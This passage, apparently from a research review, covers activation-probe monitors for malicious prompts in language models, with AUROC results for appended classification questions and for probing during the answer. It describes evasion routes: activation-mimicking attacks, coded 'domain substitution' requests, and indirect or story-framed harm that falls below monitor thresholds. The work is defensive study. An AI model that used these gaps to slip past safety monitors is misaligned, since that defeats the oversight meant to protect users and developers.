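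Unfamiliar data was a bigger problem than typos. On seven datasets left out of training, the probe caught 38.9% of malicious prompts at the 1% rate even without typing errors, and the appended text raised this to 47.2%. Domain substitution is more like unfamiliar data than like a typo. It changes words throughout the message, and those words keep their new role to the end, so taking the reading a few tokens later cannot undo the change.

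### Asking the model to classify the message

The appended text can also ask a question, as the classification instruction in *Prompted to Discriminate* does. The paper compared several additions of similar length on three models, always testing on datasets absent from training. The figures are average changes in AUROC, in points, compared with no addition:

| Text after the message | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
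|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Request to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The gain was larger in a separate test of whether different sources of malicious prompts share a direction. The researchers computed a difference of means from all sources but one and tested it on the remaining source. On Gemma, appending text raised AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93. Any appended text, including the unrelated fact, produced most of this rise, so most of it cannot be due to the classification question.

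Where the probe reads is a better explanation. With appended text, the probe always reads after the same words instead of at the end of the user's message, where the activation may depend a lot on how the message is written. On Gemma, the malicious directions from different sources were nearly perpendicular without appended text, with an average cosine of 0.18, but a classification question raised the average to 0.90. On Llama and Qwen, a direction transferred well between sources even without appended text, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96, so there was little to improve.

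The question itself accounts for the smaller gains in the table. A model that is about to write a label may gather relevant information about the message at that point, where a probe can easily read it. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well, so the paper leaves open whether a request to classify makes every property of a message easier to read or mainly its harmfulness.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, naming the real classes raised the average detection rate for malicious prompts by 20 percentage points on Llama, 24 on Gemma and 5 on Qwen. The A and B labels lowered it by 8 points on Llama. Naming the real classes also lowered the detection rate in some cases, such as from 14.9% to 0.5% for Qwen on one collection of prompt injections.

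To detect domain substitution, a developer could append a question asking the model whether the message might really be about another subject. The models in Firoozfar and colleagues' study detected coded language fairly well when instructed to look for it, and the appended question would give that instruction without changing the user's message or the answer. The developer would also have to test the method on real builders' messages, because a model told to look for hidden meanings may find them in harmless messages.

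### Reading activations during the answer

A probe can also keep running after the model starts to answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that a harmful prompt leads to a harmful exchange if the model complies, but not if it refuses. The first few words of the answer often show which is happening. *ForeSight* (2026) tries to use the activations after the first token of the answer to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful.

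*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a kind of attack that made the activations at the end of the prompt resemble those for a harmless request. Five methods that made their decision before the model began answering all failed against it. A second probe on the first few tokens of the answer could detect the harm and stop the model. With both probes, the defence succeeded against 96.7% of attacks on a Llama model, compared with 88.3% for an earlier method. On a Mistral model, the defence with both probes succeeded against only 62.2%.

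A probe that scores better when applied closer to the reply isn't always better at detecting harm. Mishra and colleagues applied Latent Guard at the last token before the reply instead of at the end of the instruction. It then caught 43.9% of reworded harmful prompts, 7.4 points more than the models' refusals did at the same false-positive rate. They attribute the gain to a more accurate measure of the model's decision, which also picks up cautious replies that their list of refusal phrases had missed.

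The answer to a disguised request may reveal an inference that the prompt did not require. Suppose the friends ask when the crane should arrive, and the model begins to reply that it should come last and stay out of the sun. That advice makes much more sense for a cake than for a crane, so the model has probably inferred the real subject. Each token's activation depends on everything before it, so a probe on the answer also has access to the prompt without any special design.

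But the answer can also stay entirely in the surface domain, like the advice about site visits that the friends could translate back themselves. Even an answer that serves the hidden purpose may give only a weak signal. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up a signal over the tokens of an answer and compares the total with a threshold set to keep false positives low. The total sometimes stayed below the threshold when the harmful content was indirect, such as when it was framed as a story, or when it took up only a small part of an otherwise harmless answer.

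ForeSight's training labels come from an external evaluator that judges the finished answer. If the evaluator mistakes a disguised harmful answer for a harmless one, the probe learns to classify similar answers as harmless, even when the model's internal representations encode their real subject.
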